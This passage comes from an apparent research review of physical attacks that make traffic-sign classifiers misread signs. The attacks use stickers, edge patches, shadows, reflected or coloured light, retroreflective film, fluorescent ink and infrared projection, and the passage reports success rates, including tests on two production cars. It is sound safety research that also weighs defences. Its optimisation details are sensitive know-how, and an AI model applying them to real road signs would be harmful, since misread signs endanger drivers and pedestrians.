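For each colour $\hat{p}$ in the design, the program measures the distance to every colour $p'$ the printer can produce and multiplies these distances together. Suppose a printer can only make black (0) and white (1). A mid-grey of 0.5 then scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while black scores 0 × 1 = 0. A colour the printer can match exactly adds nothing to the score, so the optimisation moves towards printable colours.

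The last term makes the attack work from different viewpoints. $J$ is the loss, which is small when the classifier $f_\theta$ gives the target class $y^*$. The images $x_i$ include real photographs of the sign at various distances and angles and in different light, along with images whose crop and brightness were changed synthetically. The function $T_i$ moves the stickers with the sign, so they rotate when it does. Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs because they expected purely synthetic changes to miss some physical effects.

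They then photographed each altered sign from 5 to 40 feet away, using 15 combinations of distance and angle. For the drive-by test, they mounted a phone in a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign, and approached at up to 20 mph. They cropped and classified every tenth frame. The table shows the share of images in which the attack produced its target class.

| Alteration | Network | Intended misreading | Fixed positions | Drive-by |
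|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster with faint changes | LISA-CNN | Stop as 45 mph | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | LISA-CNN | Stop as 45 mph | 66.67% | – |
| Abstract-art stickers | LISA-CNN | Stop as 45 mph | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract-art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Stop as 80 km/h | 80% | 87.5% |
| Poster with a faded arrow | LISA-CNN | Right turn as stop | 73.33% | – |

The networks classified the unaltered stop signs correctly in every drive-by frame, so the changes to the signs caused the errors. The graffiti-style stickers failed in five photographs, all taken from 10 feet or closer, and in four of these the network still classified the sign as "stop". A moving car takes most of its pictures from further away, where the stickers worked every time.

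In this result, the network read a stop sign as a speed limit, but Eykholt and colleagues did not test whether they could make it read one speed limit as another. That might well be easier, because only the digits would have to change, whereas a stop sign differs from a speed-limit sign in shape, colour and text. In the right-turn test, the mask covered only the arrow, and in the four photographs where the network did not predict the target class, it still misread the sign, usually as another warning sign. Eykholt and colleagues suspect that small changes are enough because warning signs look so alike. Speed-limit signs also look alike, so the same may be true of them.

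There is less direct evidence on speed-limit signs. Pavlitska and colleagues attacked stored images of 30 signs, and the results varied widely between networks. But the altered signs they filmed were stop signs. In a small physical test from 2026, MohajerAnsari and colleagues put two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign, and undefended networks misread 10 of 16 photographs.

The high success rates have also been hard to repeat. Pavlitska and colleagues printed altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. Their method resembles RP2 but uses synthetic changes instead of real photographs. It succeeded in 100% of frames against LISA-CNN, but against GTSRB-CNN a subtle version succeeded in only 2.71% and a more visible one in 4.62%. A third network, which straightens the image before classifying it, resisted the subtle version completely on German signs but failed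 in every frame under the more visible one. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) reports that the code for finding sticker positions was not public and that the published positions for stop signs gave poor results. RP2 has also had mixed results on production cars.

### A patch that leaves the digits alone

Most patches cover the digits or the arrow, which distinguish one sign from another. Drivers look there too, so they are likely to notice the change. A patch may also have to stay on the sign for a long time, which gives people more chances to spot it. Ji and colleagues therefore placed theirs in a narrow ring along the sign's edge.

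A segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to an object, finds the outline of each sign. The ring along this outline is as wide as 4% of the image's shorter side and covers less than 10% of the image on average. A second network, the generator, fills the ring with a pattern based on the sign's own texture. During training, one part of the loss penalises colours that differ from those nearby. Another part penalises unnatural texture, but it takes full effect only once the colours are close.

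The attack itself works on the logit, the raw score $z_y$ that the classifier gives the true class before softmax. Ji and colleagues minimise its average over random changes to the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_y\big(T_i(x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

Each $T_i$ rotates the image by up to 15° and slightly alters its size, brightness and contrast, and $N$ is 4. According to Ji and colleagues, the logit gives more stable gradients than the softmax output. However, a lower logit doesn't guarantee a wrong label. If the true class falls from 12 to 7 while its nearest rival falls from 8 to 5, the classifier still gives the right answer. The attack is also untargeted.

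Ji and colleagues tested the patch attack on 265 images from TSRD, a Chinese collection, with five images for each of 53 sign classes. All the networks read these images correctly without the patch. Over 100 rounds of training, the attack's success rate peaked at 91.95% of images for MobileNetV3, 89.23% for ResNet18, 84.09% for GTSRB-CNN and 80.08% for ResNet50. The lowest rates during training were between 31% and 52%. MobileNetV3 and ResNet18 were easier to fool than GTSRB-CNN, and patches made for the other three networks worked poorly on it. Its weakness in other studies may therefore depend partly on the attack used. This version of GTSRB-CNN also took 128×128-pixel images, much larger than the usual 32×32.

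The physical test used whole altered signs, printed on A4 paper and photographed in daylight with a phone. The signs were designed to fool GTSRB-CNN and did so in 78.3% of photographs. They also fooled three networks that were not used in the design, MobileNetV3 (43.3%), ResNet18 (46.7%) and ResNet50 (51.7%). All four networks classified the unaltered printed signs correctly.

The photographs were taken from 0.5 to 1.5 m away, and the attack succeeded less often as the distance grew. An A4 page is 21 cm wide, so a printed sign at 1.5 m looks about as large as a 90 cm road sign at 6 m. The 1.3-megapixel camera described earlier would record that road sign as about 25 pixels wide at 60 m, and the ring would be about one pixel wide. Ji and colleagues found that wider rings worked better, but these also cover more of the sign's content. The attack may therefore work best when a car is so close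 that it has little time left to use the sign, though only a test with full-size signs could settle this.

### Leaves, logos and blank signs

A patch can be a fallen leaf instead of a printed sticker. Etim and Szefer (2024), in *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, pasted pictures of maple, oak and poplar leaves onto five images from LISA. They chose leaves because a leaf on a sign looks like an accident, which makes an attack hard to prove. The attacker cannot design a leaf's colours, but can choose its position, size and rotation. A program tried a grid of positions, eight rotations, and sizes from 10% to 50% of the sign's area, and kept the combination that gave a wrong answer with the highest confidence score.

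LISA-CNN misread 10 of the 15 combinations of sign and leaf. All three leaves caused errors on the right-turn, pedestrian-crossing and merge signs, but only the maple leaf did on the stop sign, and none did on the yield sign. The classifier read the merge sign as a pedestrian crossing with about 97% confidence. The test included no speed-limit signs, and the researchers added every leaf digitally. They also searched each time for the position most likely to cause an error, so 10 out of 15 is not the chance that a leaf blown onto a sign would cause one.

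An attacker can also make an object that isn't a traffic sign look like one to the classifier. In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) started with company logos and blank round signs. Their detector searched for circles, so it sometimes picked up a logo by mistake. A system can normally discard such detections, because the classifier's confidence is low and its answer changes from frame to frame. They altered the logos so that the classifier gave the same wrong answer with high confidence.

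Their objective compares the target class $T$ with its strongest rival:

$$F(x) = \max\Big(\max_{j \neq T} z_j(x) - z_T(x),\; -K\Big)$$

Minimising $F$ raises the target's logit above all the others until it leads by $K$. If $K$ is 5, the target's confidence score is then about 148 times the runner-up's. This avoids a problem with Ji and colleagues' loss, which can lower the true class's logit without another class overtaking it.

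Sitawarin and colleagues average this objective over random changes of perspective, brightness and resolution. On 1,000 altered German signs, a standard digital attack without this averaging succeeded 96.38% of the time, but 89.75% of its successful images stopped working after random changes. Their attack succeeded 99.07% of the time, and only 3.6% of its successful images stopped working after them.

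They then printed two examples of each type as 30-inch posters and drove towards them at about 10 mph with a camera behind the windshield. The attack produced its target class in 95.74% of detected frames for altered traffic signs, 95.24% for signs that started out blank, and 56.60% for logos. An approach from 80 feet at that speed gives the classifier only about 33 frames, so each figure rests on a small sample. Still, this is one of the few tests with both a moving car and an automatic detector, though the detector was a simple circle finder. The published examples include logos and blank signs read as "stop" and "no passing". A fake speed-limit sign would be a different danger from a misread one, because it could introduce a limit where no such sign exists.

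### Patches under realistic geometry and lighting

The physical tests each involve a handful of signs, while digital tests often paste patches onto images without matching the angle or the light. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) tried to combine the scale of digital tests with the realism of physical ones in *REAP*, a benchmark of 14,651 signs in real street photographs. For each sign, they worked out how a patch would look from the camera's angle and in the light of that scene.

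The researchers adjust the patch's lighting with the formula $P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta$, where $P$ is the patch's pixel values, α sets the contrast and β sets the brightness. On a dim sign, for example, the white parts of a patch turn grey and its contrast shrinks. The researchers chose this method after testing several against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs with and without a printed patch.

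The white-box attack used the same patch for all signs in a class. It targeted Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO (unrelated to the training method of the same name), three detectors that both find and name signs. For comparison, Hingun and colleagues ran a typical synthetic test, in which they pasted a clean drawing of a sign onto a background and rotated it slightly. Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate in the synthetic test, followed by the rate on real signs grouped into 11 classes.

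| Patch size | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 inches | 73.1% / 39.2% | 88.6% / 38.9% | 56.9% / 28.0% |
| 10×20 inches | 88.3% / 56.1% | 91.1% / 52.8% | 72.6% / 38.4% |
| Two of 10×20 inches | 99.6% / 82.0% | 100% / 86.1% | 96.4% / 83.5% |

Realistic rendering cut the success of the smallest patch by half or more for YOLOF and DINO, and by nearly half for Faster R-CNN. On a 36-inch stop sign, the three patch sizes cover about 9%, 19% and 37% of the surface, so only a very conspicuous patch worked most of the time on all three detectors. The synthetic results also did not reliably predict which sign classes would be easiest to attack.

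Lighting affected the patches' success more than geometry did. When Hingun and colleagues turned off the lighting adjustment, their success rate rose by 23 percentage points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN. This suggests many digital tests overstate the effect of patches by making them too bright.

These figures do not translate directly into speed-limit errors. An attack succeeds if the detector either misses the sign or names it wrongly, and the 11 classes are based on shape and size, so a 25 sign and a 35 sign would fall in the same class. The outline alone can also help a detector classify a sign. In an appendix to the 2022 preprint of *REAP*, even a patch over the whole sign failed about a third of the time on average against one specially trained detector, which mostly confused signs of the same shape. However, a patch fitted to one sign, as in RP2, could do better than a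 patch shared by a whole class. The benchmark is stronger evidence about the gap between synthetic and realistic tests than about the success rate of any single attack on the road.

### How patches compare with shadows

A patch usually covers less of the sign than a shadow does. Ji and colleagues' ring takes up less than a tenth of the image, while Zhong and colleagues' search sets no limit on the triangle's area, and one simulated shadow in the later sequence tests darkened nearly half of a sign. A shadow needs more area because the attacker can adjust so little within it. A triangular shadow has at most seven adjustable numbers, including its darkness. A patch over 5% of a 32×32 crop has about 51 pixels with three colour values each, or more than 150 adjustable numbers.

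This freedom also explains why an attacker can use a patch, but not a shadow, to make the classifier predict a chosen class. Eykholt and colleagues chose 45 mph as the target and got the classifier to predict it.

The advantage is less clear when the attacker will accept any wrong answer. Ji and colleagues tested an edge patch and a shadow on the same ResNet18 and found similar success rates. Both did better than Brown and colleagues' patch, but that method usually has to make one pattern work on many images, while the shadow search can fit each image separately.

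An attacker must reach the sign to attach a patch and leaves evidence behind, but the patch works for as long as it stays up. A shadow needs only an object between the light and the sign, but it depends on a single strong light source and moves with the sun. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) and *Trapped by Their Own Light* (2025) describe patches that stay on the sign but take effect only under special light or a car's headlights.

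It's harder to say whether shadows or patches are more visible to people. Ji and colleagues found that shadows changed the average pixel about three times as much as their edge patch did (19.1 against 6.3), but they used image-similarity formulas and did not ask any drivers. People see shadows on signs every day and may ignore a large dark triangle more readily than a thin strip of odd colours. *Trapped by Their Own Light* included a user study, in which people rated its headlight-activated patches at least 1.9 times as stealthy as earlier patches. An attack may also succeed even when it is visible. Brown and colleagues point out that many systems run without a person checking every input, and that someone who notices a patch may take it for art.

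## How lighting strengthens, weakens or creates the effect

A shadow attack's success depends partly on how dark the shadow is. Zhong and colleagues repeated their digital attack with twelve values of the shadow coefficient k. For four of these values, the table shows the share of test images that the classifier mislabeled. The second column shows the share of light that each shadow would remove from the white part of a sign, assuming a starting lightness of 80 as in the earlier example.

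| k | Light removed from a white surface | Success on LISA | Success on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 96% | 100% | 97.37% |
| 0.43 | 86% | 98.23% | 90.47% |
| 0.55 | 76% | 93.18% | 84.25% |
| 0.70 | 58% | 72.71% | 66.73% |

The attack still worked on roughly 70% of images when the shadow removed little more than half the light, but effective positions were harder to find with weaker shadows. On LISA, successful searches took an average of 27 queries at k = 0.20 and 293 at k = 0.70. On GTSRB, the average rose from 98 to 343. If fewer positions work, a real shadow that lands slightly off target is also more likely to fail.

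### What makes a shadow dark

An outdoor sign receives some light directly from the sun, and some that the sky and surroundings scatter onto it. A piece of cardboard in front of the sun blocks mainly the direct light. If $E_d$ is the direct light and $E_s$ is the scattered light, the share of light that still reaches the shadowed area is roughly:

$$r = \frac{E_s}{E_s + E_d}$$

On a clear day, most of the light is direct, so r is small and the shadow is dark. Under an overcast sky, nearly all the light is scattered, so r is close to 1 and the cardboard casts no clear triangle on the sign.

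Several light sources weaken a shadow in the same way. If two equally strong lamps light a sign and an object blocks one, the shadowed area still gets half the light, which gives a k of about 0.75 for a white surface with a lightness of 80. This shadow is fainter than any Zhong and colleagues tested, and they list multiple light sources among the conditions in which their attack is less effective.

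At night there may be no light strong enough to cast a useful shadow, which is why the stairwell test used a flashlight. An approaching car's headlights would shine on the whole sign, including the shadowed part, and would probably make the shadow fainter as the car got closer. The stairwell test had no second light of this kind.

### A shadow that moves with the sun

Sunlight also changes direction during the day, so the shadow of a fixed object moves across the sign. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this to make a sign misleading only at a chosen time, such as the morning rush hour. They simulated this on eight German speed-limit signs, each facing south at a latitude of 45°. A virtual piece of cardboard stood one metre in front of each sign, placed so that its shadow would fall in the right position at 8:30 a.m. They then generated an image for every second from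 8:25 to 8:35.

In the main example, the classifier read a 30 km/h sign correctly until 8:28:06. It read the sign as 80 from 8:28:07 to 8:30:06 and as 20 from 8:30:07 to 8:30:52, then correctly again. The attack worked at some point on all eight signs, lasting from dozens of seconds to several minutes.

On an equinox, the shadow in this set-up would slide sideways by about 1.7 cm a minute, so the whole period of errors would cover less than 5 cm of movement. At 8:30, the shadow was six seconds, or less than 2 mm, from the point where the reading changed from 80 to 20. The same piece of cardboard can therefore make the classifier read a dangerously high limit for one car and a very low one for the next. The movement hardly matters within a single approach, because the shadow shifts by only about a millimetre in four seconds.

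Zhong and colleagues expect the effect to return at the same time on later days if the weather stays similar, which seems optimistic for much of the year. Around an equinox, the sun's height at a given time changes by about 0.4° daily, which would move this shadow by about 3 cm a day. The cardboard would probably need adjusting within a few days. Near a solstice, its position would work for longer because the sun's path changes slowly.

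The simulation also gives the shadow a sharp edge. The sun is about half a degree wide in the sky, so the edge of a real shadow cast from this distance would be blurred over at least 2 cm, or close to one pixel in a 32×32 crop of a 90 cm sign. The attack might still work with that much blur, but the eight signs don't show whether it would, because they were all digital images.

### Adding light instead of removing it

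A mirror or flashlight can brighten part of a sign. Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, found that they could not simulate this by reversing the shadow method, because raising the lightness channel alone does not reproduce how strong light changes the saturation of red areas or creates reflections on black ones. These effects also depend on the sign's surface, so two signs that look alike can respond differently to the same light.

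They therefore trained a network, the generator, to draw the light:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + G_\theta(x, M)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image and $M$ is a mask that marks the lit area, usually a circle. The generator $G_\theta$ outputs how the light changes each pixel. During training, it learns to make $x_{\text{adv}}$ match an example image of the same sign with light on it.

For the digital tests, Hsiao and colleagues made these examples by hand, adjusting the colours in the lit area of four images from each sign class until the result looked natural. The success rates therefore depend on how well they judged what light on a sign looks like. For the physical tests, they filmed each sign with and without real light and retrained the generator on the footage.

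The attack then adjusts the circle's centre and, if needed, its radius to find a circle that fools the classifier. Hsiao and colleagues used zeroth-order optimisation, the method that had failed for Zhong and colleagues. They too found places where the slope vanished, so their program restarts from another random position when it reaches one. In their comparison, zeroth-order optimisation eventually found stronger attacks than particle swarm optimisation did.

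They split the images by average lightness into a "day" group (above 60) and a "night" group (10 to 30) and left out the rest. They attacked the two standard networks and a second, more accurate network for each dataset.

| Images | Network | Accuracy without the attack | Success, 120 queries | Success, 400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, day | GTSRB-CNN | 91.5% | 65.1% | 75.2% |
| GTSRB, day | Second network | 98.5% | 60.9% | 71.9% |
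| GTSRB, night | GTSRB-CNN | 93.3% | 94.2% | 97.5% |
| GTSRB, night | Second network | 98.8% | 93.4% | 94.9% |
| LISA, day | LISA-CNN | 99.9% | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| LISA, day | Second network | 99.9% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| LISA, night | LISA-CNN | 99.2% | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| LISA, night | Second network | 99.2% | 98.8% | 99.2% |

Added light works better on dark images, while a shadow needs a bright scene. The same spot of light stands out more on a dim sign. Adding 20 to a pixel's brightness doubles it if the pixel starts at 20, but raises it by only a quarter if it starts at 80.

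In Hsiao and colleagues' tests on LISA, attack success against the second network rose from 73.0% by day to 98.8% at night, almost as large an increase as on GTSRB. These results don't fit well with their statement that the difference between day and night appears only on GTSRB, or with their suggestion that LISA's many night images make its networks more robust in the dark.

The shape of the light also matters. In a test on 100 images from each dataset, attacks using a circle of light succeeded on 81.3% of GTSRB images and 63.2% of LISA images, compared with 68.8% and 29.5% for a triangle. Circles are simpler to search for, and Hsiao and colleagues suggest that training images also contain few perfect circles of light. The result may not apply to shadows, since light and shadow change the image in different ways.

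Hsiao and colleagues ran their physical test on four signs on their university campus, reflecting sunlight onto them with a round mirror by day and using a flashlight at night. The classifier misread all four signs under both kinds of light. It misread a "general caution" sign as "right-of-way at the next intersection" with 62% confidence by day and 99% at night. The researchers present these results as individual photographs rather than as a share of frames misread during an approach, so the results show that the attack can work but not how reliably.

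### Coloured reflections

An attacker using plain sunlight has few choices. *RFLA* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) also used a mirror, but passed the light through coloured plastic and a paper cut-out to control its colour and shape. The program places the corners of a shape on a circle, and particle swarm optimisation searches over the circle's position and size, the corners, the colour and the transparency. A triangle needs nine numbers, only two or three more than a triangular shadow, but four of them describe how the light looks rather than where it falls.

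A coloured patch of light fooled GTSRB-CNN on all 200 digital images of stop signs tested, whatever the patch's shape. Against LISA-CNN it succeeded on 68.5% of the images with a triangle, 92.5% with a rectangle and 97.5% with a hexagon. LISA-CNN is usually the easier of the two networks to fool, so which network is more vulnerable may depend on the kind of attack. Stop signs are also mostly red, and the patch might behave differently on the white background of a speed-limit sign.

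Wang, Yao and colleagues ran their physical tests on printed pictures of everyday objects, not traffic signs. They shone light onto the pictures and took 48 photographs for each light source from two metres away. The success rates were 81.25% in sunlight and 87.5% with a flashlight. For signs, they show only a few examples, including one in which GTSRB-CNN classified a stop sign as a 30 km/h limit with 99.99% confidence. They also expect reflected light to work poorly in fog and rain.

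### Film that lights up in a car's headlights

An attacker who uses a mirror to reflect sunlight onto a sign has to keep the mirror aimed, and both the attacker and the sun have to be in the right place. Retroreflective film avoids this problem because its tiny glass beads or prisms send light back towards the source. Much of the light from a car's headlights therefore returns towards the car and its camera.

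The researchers behind *Trapped by Their Own Light* stuck such film onto signs in matching colours, for example white film on a white background. By day it blends in, but in headlights it looks different from the surface around it. They searched for a position and size that would make a classifier wrong at night and right by day. With equal weight on the two goals, the objective is:

$$\min_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[f_{\text{true}}(x_{\text{night}}) - f_{\text{true}}(x_{\text{day}})\big]$$

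The variable $q$ is the patch's position and size, and $x_{\text{night}}$ and $x_{\text{day}}$ are simulated images of the sign in headlights and in daylight. The function $f_{\text{true}}$ is the confidence score of the correct sign, and the average is over random changes of light and camera angle. Suppose one patch lowers the score to 0.10 at night and 0.50 by day, for a total of 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40. Another lowers it to 0.20 at night but leaves it at 0.95 by day, for a total of 0.20 − 0.95 = −0.75. The search selects the second patch because drivers and cars are less likely to detect a problem by day.

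In simulation, optimised patches made the system miss or misread a US stop sign or a 65 mph sign at least 80% of the time for eight of the ten combinations of sign and network. One detector almost always recognised the stop sign despite the patches. Patches placed at random succeeded at most 24% of the time and usually much less often, so the film's brightness alone explains only a small part of the effect.

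They then put real signs outdoors, 15 m from a camera and a headlight, and measured how often the attack succeeded as evening fell. They recorded the surrounding light in lux, a unit for the amount of light falling on a surface. Direct sun gives roughly 100,000 lux and a well-lit office about 500. On the stop sign, the attack succeeded in 41.5% of images at 1,170 lux, 85.9% at 900 lux (about 20 minutes before sunset) and 100% at 530 lux. On the 65 mph sign, it succeeded in more than 90% of images even at 4,000 lux.

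The researchers also drove towards the signs at 5, 15 and 25 km/h, using their own camera and networks. The 65 mph sign was again the easier target. At every speed and distance from 50 m down to 15 m, the attack on it succeeded in at least 96% of frames against one network and in all frames against the other. On the stop sign, the attack succeeded in 87% to 100% of frames beyond 35 m but in only 28% to 78% between 15 and 20 m. At short range the headlights strike the sign at a steeper angle, so less of their light reaches the film and returns to the camera.

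This pattern could matter for a car with spatial memorization, because if a patch fails at 20 m, the system could read the sign correctly and remember that reading. The correct reading may come too late for the car to stop comfortably at a stop sign, but it could still replace a misread speed limit before the car passes the sign.

### The film on two production cars

The team also tested the film on a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note, using a Japanese 30 km/h sign. They drove each car towards the sign 20 times at 5 km/h, starting 50 m away, and checked the car's display. They repeated this without the attack.

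| Car | Sign recognised without the attack | Sign recognised with the attack | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Yaris | 95% | 40% | 60% |
| Nissan e-Note | 90% | 25% | 75% |

The reported success rates count every run in which the car did not recognise the sign, including runs where it might have missed the sign anyway. The drop in recognition is a fairer measure, at 55 percentage points for the Yaris and 65 for the e-Note. With only 20 runs per car, these figures are uncertain. The true value behind the Yaris's 60% success rate could be from about 36% to 81%. But the drop in recognition is too large to be due to chance.

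The two cars also failed in different ways in the examples that *Trapped by Their Own Light* shows. The Yaris missed the sign and kept displaying the previous limit of 50, while the e-Note displayed 60. A driver would see a wrong limit in both cases, but only the e-Note misread one speed limit as another. The success rates do not distinguish between these two failures.

The speed was also very low. At 5 km/h a car takes 36 seconds to cover 50 m, so its camera records about ten times as many frames as it would at 50 km/h. The extra frames could help the attack by giving it more chances to cause an error, or help the car by giving it more chances to get one correct reading. We can't tell from the trial which effect is stronger at normal speeds.

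### Filtering out the reflection

The same team proposed a defence that uses polarising filters, which let through only light that vibrates in one direction. One filter goes in front of the headlights and another, turned by 90°, in front of the camera. Light that returns from the prisms in the film keeps its direction of vibration, so the camera's filter blocks it. An ordinary painted surface scatters light and mixes the directions, so some of that light still reaches the camera.

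At 15 m, the filters cut the attack's success on the stop sign from 100% to zero against both the single-stage detector and the separate classifier. On the 65 mph sign, success fell to zero against the detector but only to 25% against the classifier. The networks still recognised all the unaltered signs. The filters also stopped the attack on stop signs when the team used film with glass beads, but this film looked dark through the filters, and a dark patch on a white sign could itself disturb the classifier.

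The defence also reduces the light reaching the camera, which matters at night. Even a perfect polarising filter blocks half of unpolarised light, so two would let through at most a quarter of the headlight's scattered light. Real road signs are also retroreflective, so the filters could darken the sign itself along with the patch. The unaltered signs stayed readable in this test, but a dirty sign at a greater distance might not. The team did not test patches designed to work despite the filters.

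### Ink that glows under ultraviolet light

A retroreflective patch affects every car with its headlights on. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) designed the attack in *ITPATCH* so that they could switch it on for a chosen car or at a chosen time. They used fluorescent ink, which is transparent in normal conditions. Under an ultraviolet lamp, the ink absorbs the light and re-emits it at a longer wavelength, as a visible colour.

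The attacker has to reach the sign once to apply the ink, and later point an ultraviolet lamp at it from the roadside or another car. People cannot see the ultraviolet light, but they can see the ink glow, so the attack is hidden only until someone turns on the lamp. In one example, a car misreads a no-parking sign as a stop sign.

Yuan and colleagues tried to cause three kinds of error in ten recognition models. They report low-light success rates of at least 98.31% for making a model misname a sign and for making it detect a sign that isn't there, and at least 87.81% for hiding a sign. Low light helps because there is less other light on the sign to mask the glow.

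### Infrared light that only the camera records

Infrared light can discolour a sign in a car's camera image while the sign still looks normal to the driver. The image sensors in most cameras respond to near-infrared light, which has wavelengths just beyond what people can see, and record it as red, purple or magenta.

In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) project a pattern of small squares onto a sign by shining an infrared lamp through a printed transparent film. The squares block the light, so they keep the sign's normal colours while the area around them changes. To predict the change, the researchers use this formula:

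$$IR_c = VIS_c + \rho_c \cdot VIS_r$$

Here $VIS_c$ is the normal value of colour channel $c$ (red, green or blue), $VIS_r$ is the normal value of the red channel, and $IR_c$ is the value of channel $c$ under the lamp. The factor $\rho_c$ gives the lamp's effect on channel $c$ and shrinks as the surrounding light gets brighter. If $\rho$ for red is 0.5, a red value of 100 becomes 150. In brighter surroundings, $\rho$ might be 0.1 and the value would rise only to 110.

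The attacker can place each of the pattern's many squares independently, which gives much more control than a single shadow. Zimmer and colleagues could choose in advance which wrong speed limit to target. In the digital tests below, they tried to make the classifier read other limits as the highest or lowest in the set.

| Surrounding light | GTSRB: read as 120 km/h | GTSRB: read as 20 km/h | LISA: read as 45 mph |
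|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 99.90% | 96.10% | 100% |
| 2,000 lux | 99.58% | 92.48% | 100% |
| 3,000 lux | 95.94% | 81.43% | 99.51% |
| 4,000 lux | 62.71% | 41.05% | 97.57% |
| 5,000 lux | 10.42% | 4.67% | 56.80% |

The attack's success hardly changes up to 2,000 lux and then collapses, at least on GTSRB. Outdoor light on an overcast day often exceeds 5,000 lux, so the attack is mainly a danger at dusk, at night, in tunnels and in car parks. A stronger lamp would raise the limit. Zimmer and colleagues reached only 300 lux in their first physical tests, and 1,100 lux with a more powerful lamp.

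The researchers tested twenty patterns on real signs at about 1,000 lux, ten meant to make the classifier read a lower speed limit and ten a higher one. Indoors, every pattern worked from the standard camera position, about 4 m from the sign. Outdoors, nine of the ten lowering patterns and eight of the ten raising patterns worked. When the researchers drove past the signs at 30 km/h, starting 30 m away, the classifier gave the chosen lower limit in 98.0% of frames and the chosen higher limit in 90.0%. The car's headlights made no significant difference at distances between 4 and 9 m, probably because regulations limit how much light they may cast at sign height.

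These results come from research classifiers and from cameras without an infrared filter, which would block most of this light. Zimmer and colleagues say that car makers often leave the filter out because it costs money and makes it harder to see in the dark. Yuan and colleagues write that most commercial cameras have one. Both could be right, since cameras in cars may differ from most commercial cameras. Whether a given car model's camera has the filter determines whether the attack works at all, so a success rate from an unfiltered camera is weak evidence about a car whose camera is unknown. The fluorescent attack does not have this problem because its glow is visible light.

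Other researchers have used infrared lasers. According to Zimmer and colleagues, these attacks were untargeted because a laser spot gives an attacker too few options to make the classifier output a particular wrong sign. *Trapped by Their Own Light* also notes that the laser equipment must be within 25 m of the sign.

Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, replaced the projector with a spinning bar of infrared lights mounted in front of the sign. When the bar turns quickly, a camera with a long enough exposure records a complete disc or pattern instead of a bar. The attacker can change the pattern or switch it off remotely. The exposure time $t_{\text{exp}}$ has to last for at least one rotation:

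$$t_{\text{exp}} \geq \frac{1}{f_{\text{rot}}}$$

If the bar turns $f_{\text{rot}} = 50$ times a second, the camera must collect light for at least 1/50 of a second. Cameras use much shorter exposures in daylight, so the attack is limited to night and dawn. Kühr and colleagues tested it against 12 models, using two signs at distances of up to 20 m, and report high success rates. Like the projected pattern, the attack works only on cameras without an infrared filter.

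### What light does without an attacker

Papers on these attacks make three claims about light that are easy to confuse. An attack may keep working when the light changes, it may need a particular kind of light, or light alone may cause the error.

A printed patch doesn't need special light, although the *REAP* benchmark showed that realistic lighting can weaken it. Attacks that use shadows, retroreflective film or infrared patterns work only in the right light. This limits when an attacker can use them but also makes them hard to investigate, because an inspector who visits the sign in different light may find nothing wrong.

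The claim that lighting alone can create the effect is the most worrying for ordinary driving, because it would mean that classifiers can misread signs even when nobody is attacking them. Hsiao and colleagues raise this possibility, giving sunlight reflected from buildings as an example. But their program searched for the circle of light that confused the classifier most, and a chance reflection would usually land somewhere less harmful.

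Hsiao and colleagues' results on unaltered images suggest that dim light alone does not make the classifiers unreliable. The second GTSRB network read 98.8% of night images and 98.5% of day images correctly, and the other three networks also did about as well at night as by day. The classifiers became unreliable on dark images only once the attack added a spot of light. These figures exclude the very darkest images, which the researchers removed because the classifiers labelled them with low confidence.

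Tests with random patterns also help separate the effect of the light from that of the design. In simulations at 10 lux, Zimmer and colleagues placed infrared squares at random on German signs, and the classifier misread 45.4% of the images on average. With optimised patterns, it misread 90.6%. Random infrared squares could therefore often cause an error, whereas random retroreflective patches rarely did. But a car is unlikely to encounter scattered infrared squares by chance. In the physical tests, the classifier still read the signs correctly when the researchers shone the lamp on them without a pattern.

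Shadows from trees, poles and other signs are much more common, but the success rates of Zhong and colleagues do not apply to them, because those rates measure how often a search can find a harmful shadow. The moving-sun example gives a rough comparison. Its simulated shadow came from a shape designed to fool the classifier, yet the classifier read the sign correctly for more than seven of the ten minutes. A shadow that nobody designed would probably cause errors less often.

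The standard test sets also provide some indirect evidence, because Zhong and colleagues noticed that both contain some signs already in shadow. The best network on the full GTSRB test set misclassifies only 0.29% of images, so everyday shadows cannot be causing many errors there. But the network could still do badly on strongly shadowed signs if they are rare. If 1% of the images had a strong shadow across the sign, the network could misread more than a quarter of those and still have the same overall error rate.

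## How confidence scores move, and why a threshold misses some errors

An attack success rate measures only how often the label changed. The classifier's confidence scores change more gradually, so a system could use them to detect that something is wrong. The simplest method is a rejection threshold, a minimum score below which the system discards the classifier's answer. This catches wrong answers with low scores, but attacks and unfamiliar objects can also produce wrong answers with high scores.

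### How the label flips

Take an invented classifier with only three classes: 30, 80 and "other". The sign shows 30, and an attacker makes an alteration stronger in equal steps. The logit (raw score) for 30 falls from 6 to 3.5, the logit for 80 rises from 3 to 4.5, and "other" stays at 1. Softmax gives these confidence scores, rounded to two decimals:

| Strength of the alteration | Logits (30, 80, other) | Score for 30 | Score for 80 | Score for other | Label |
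|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 3, 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 30 |
| Half | 4.75, 3.75, 1 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 30 |
| Three-quarters | 4.125, 4.125, 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | Tie |
| Full | 3.5, 4.5, 1 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 80 |

The label stays at 30 until the two scores cross, even though the score for 30 has nearly halved by then. The ratio between two scores depends only on the difference between their logits:

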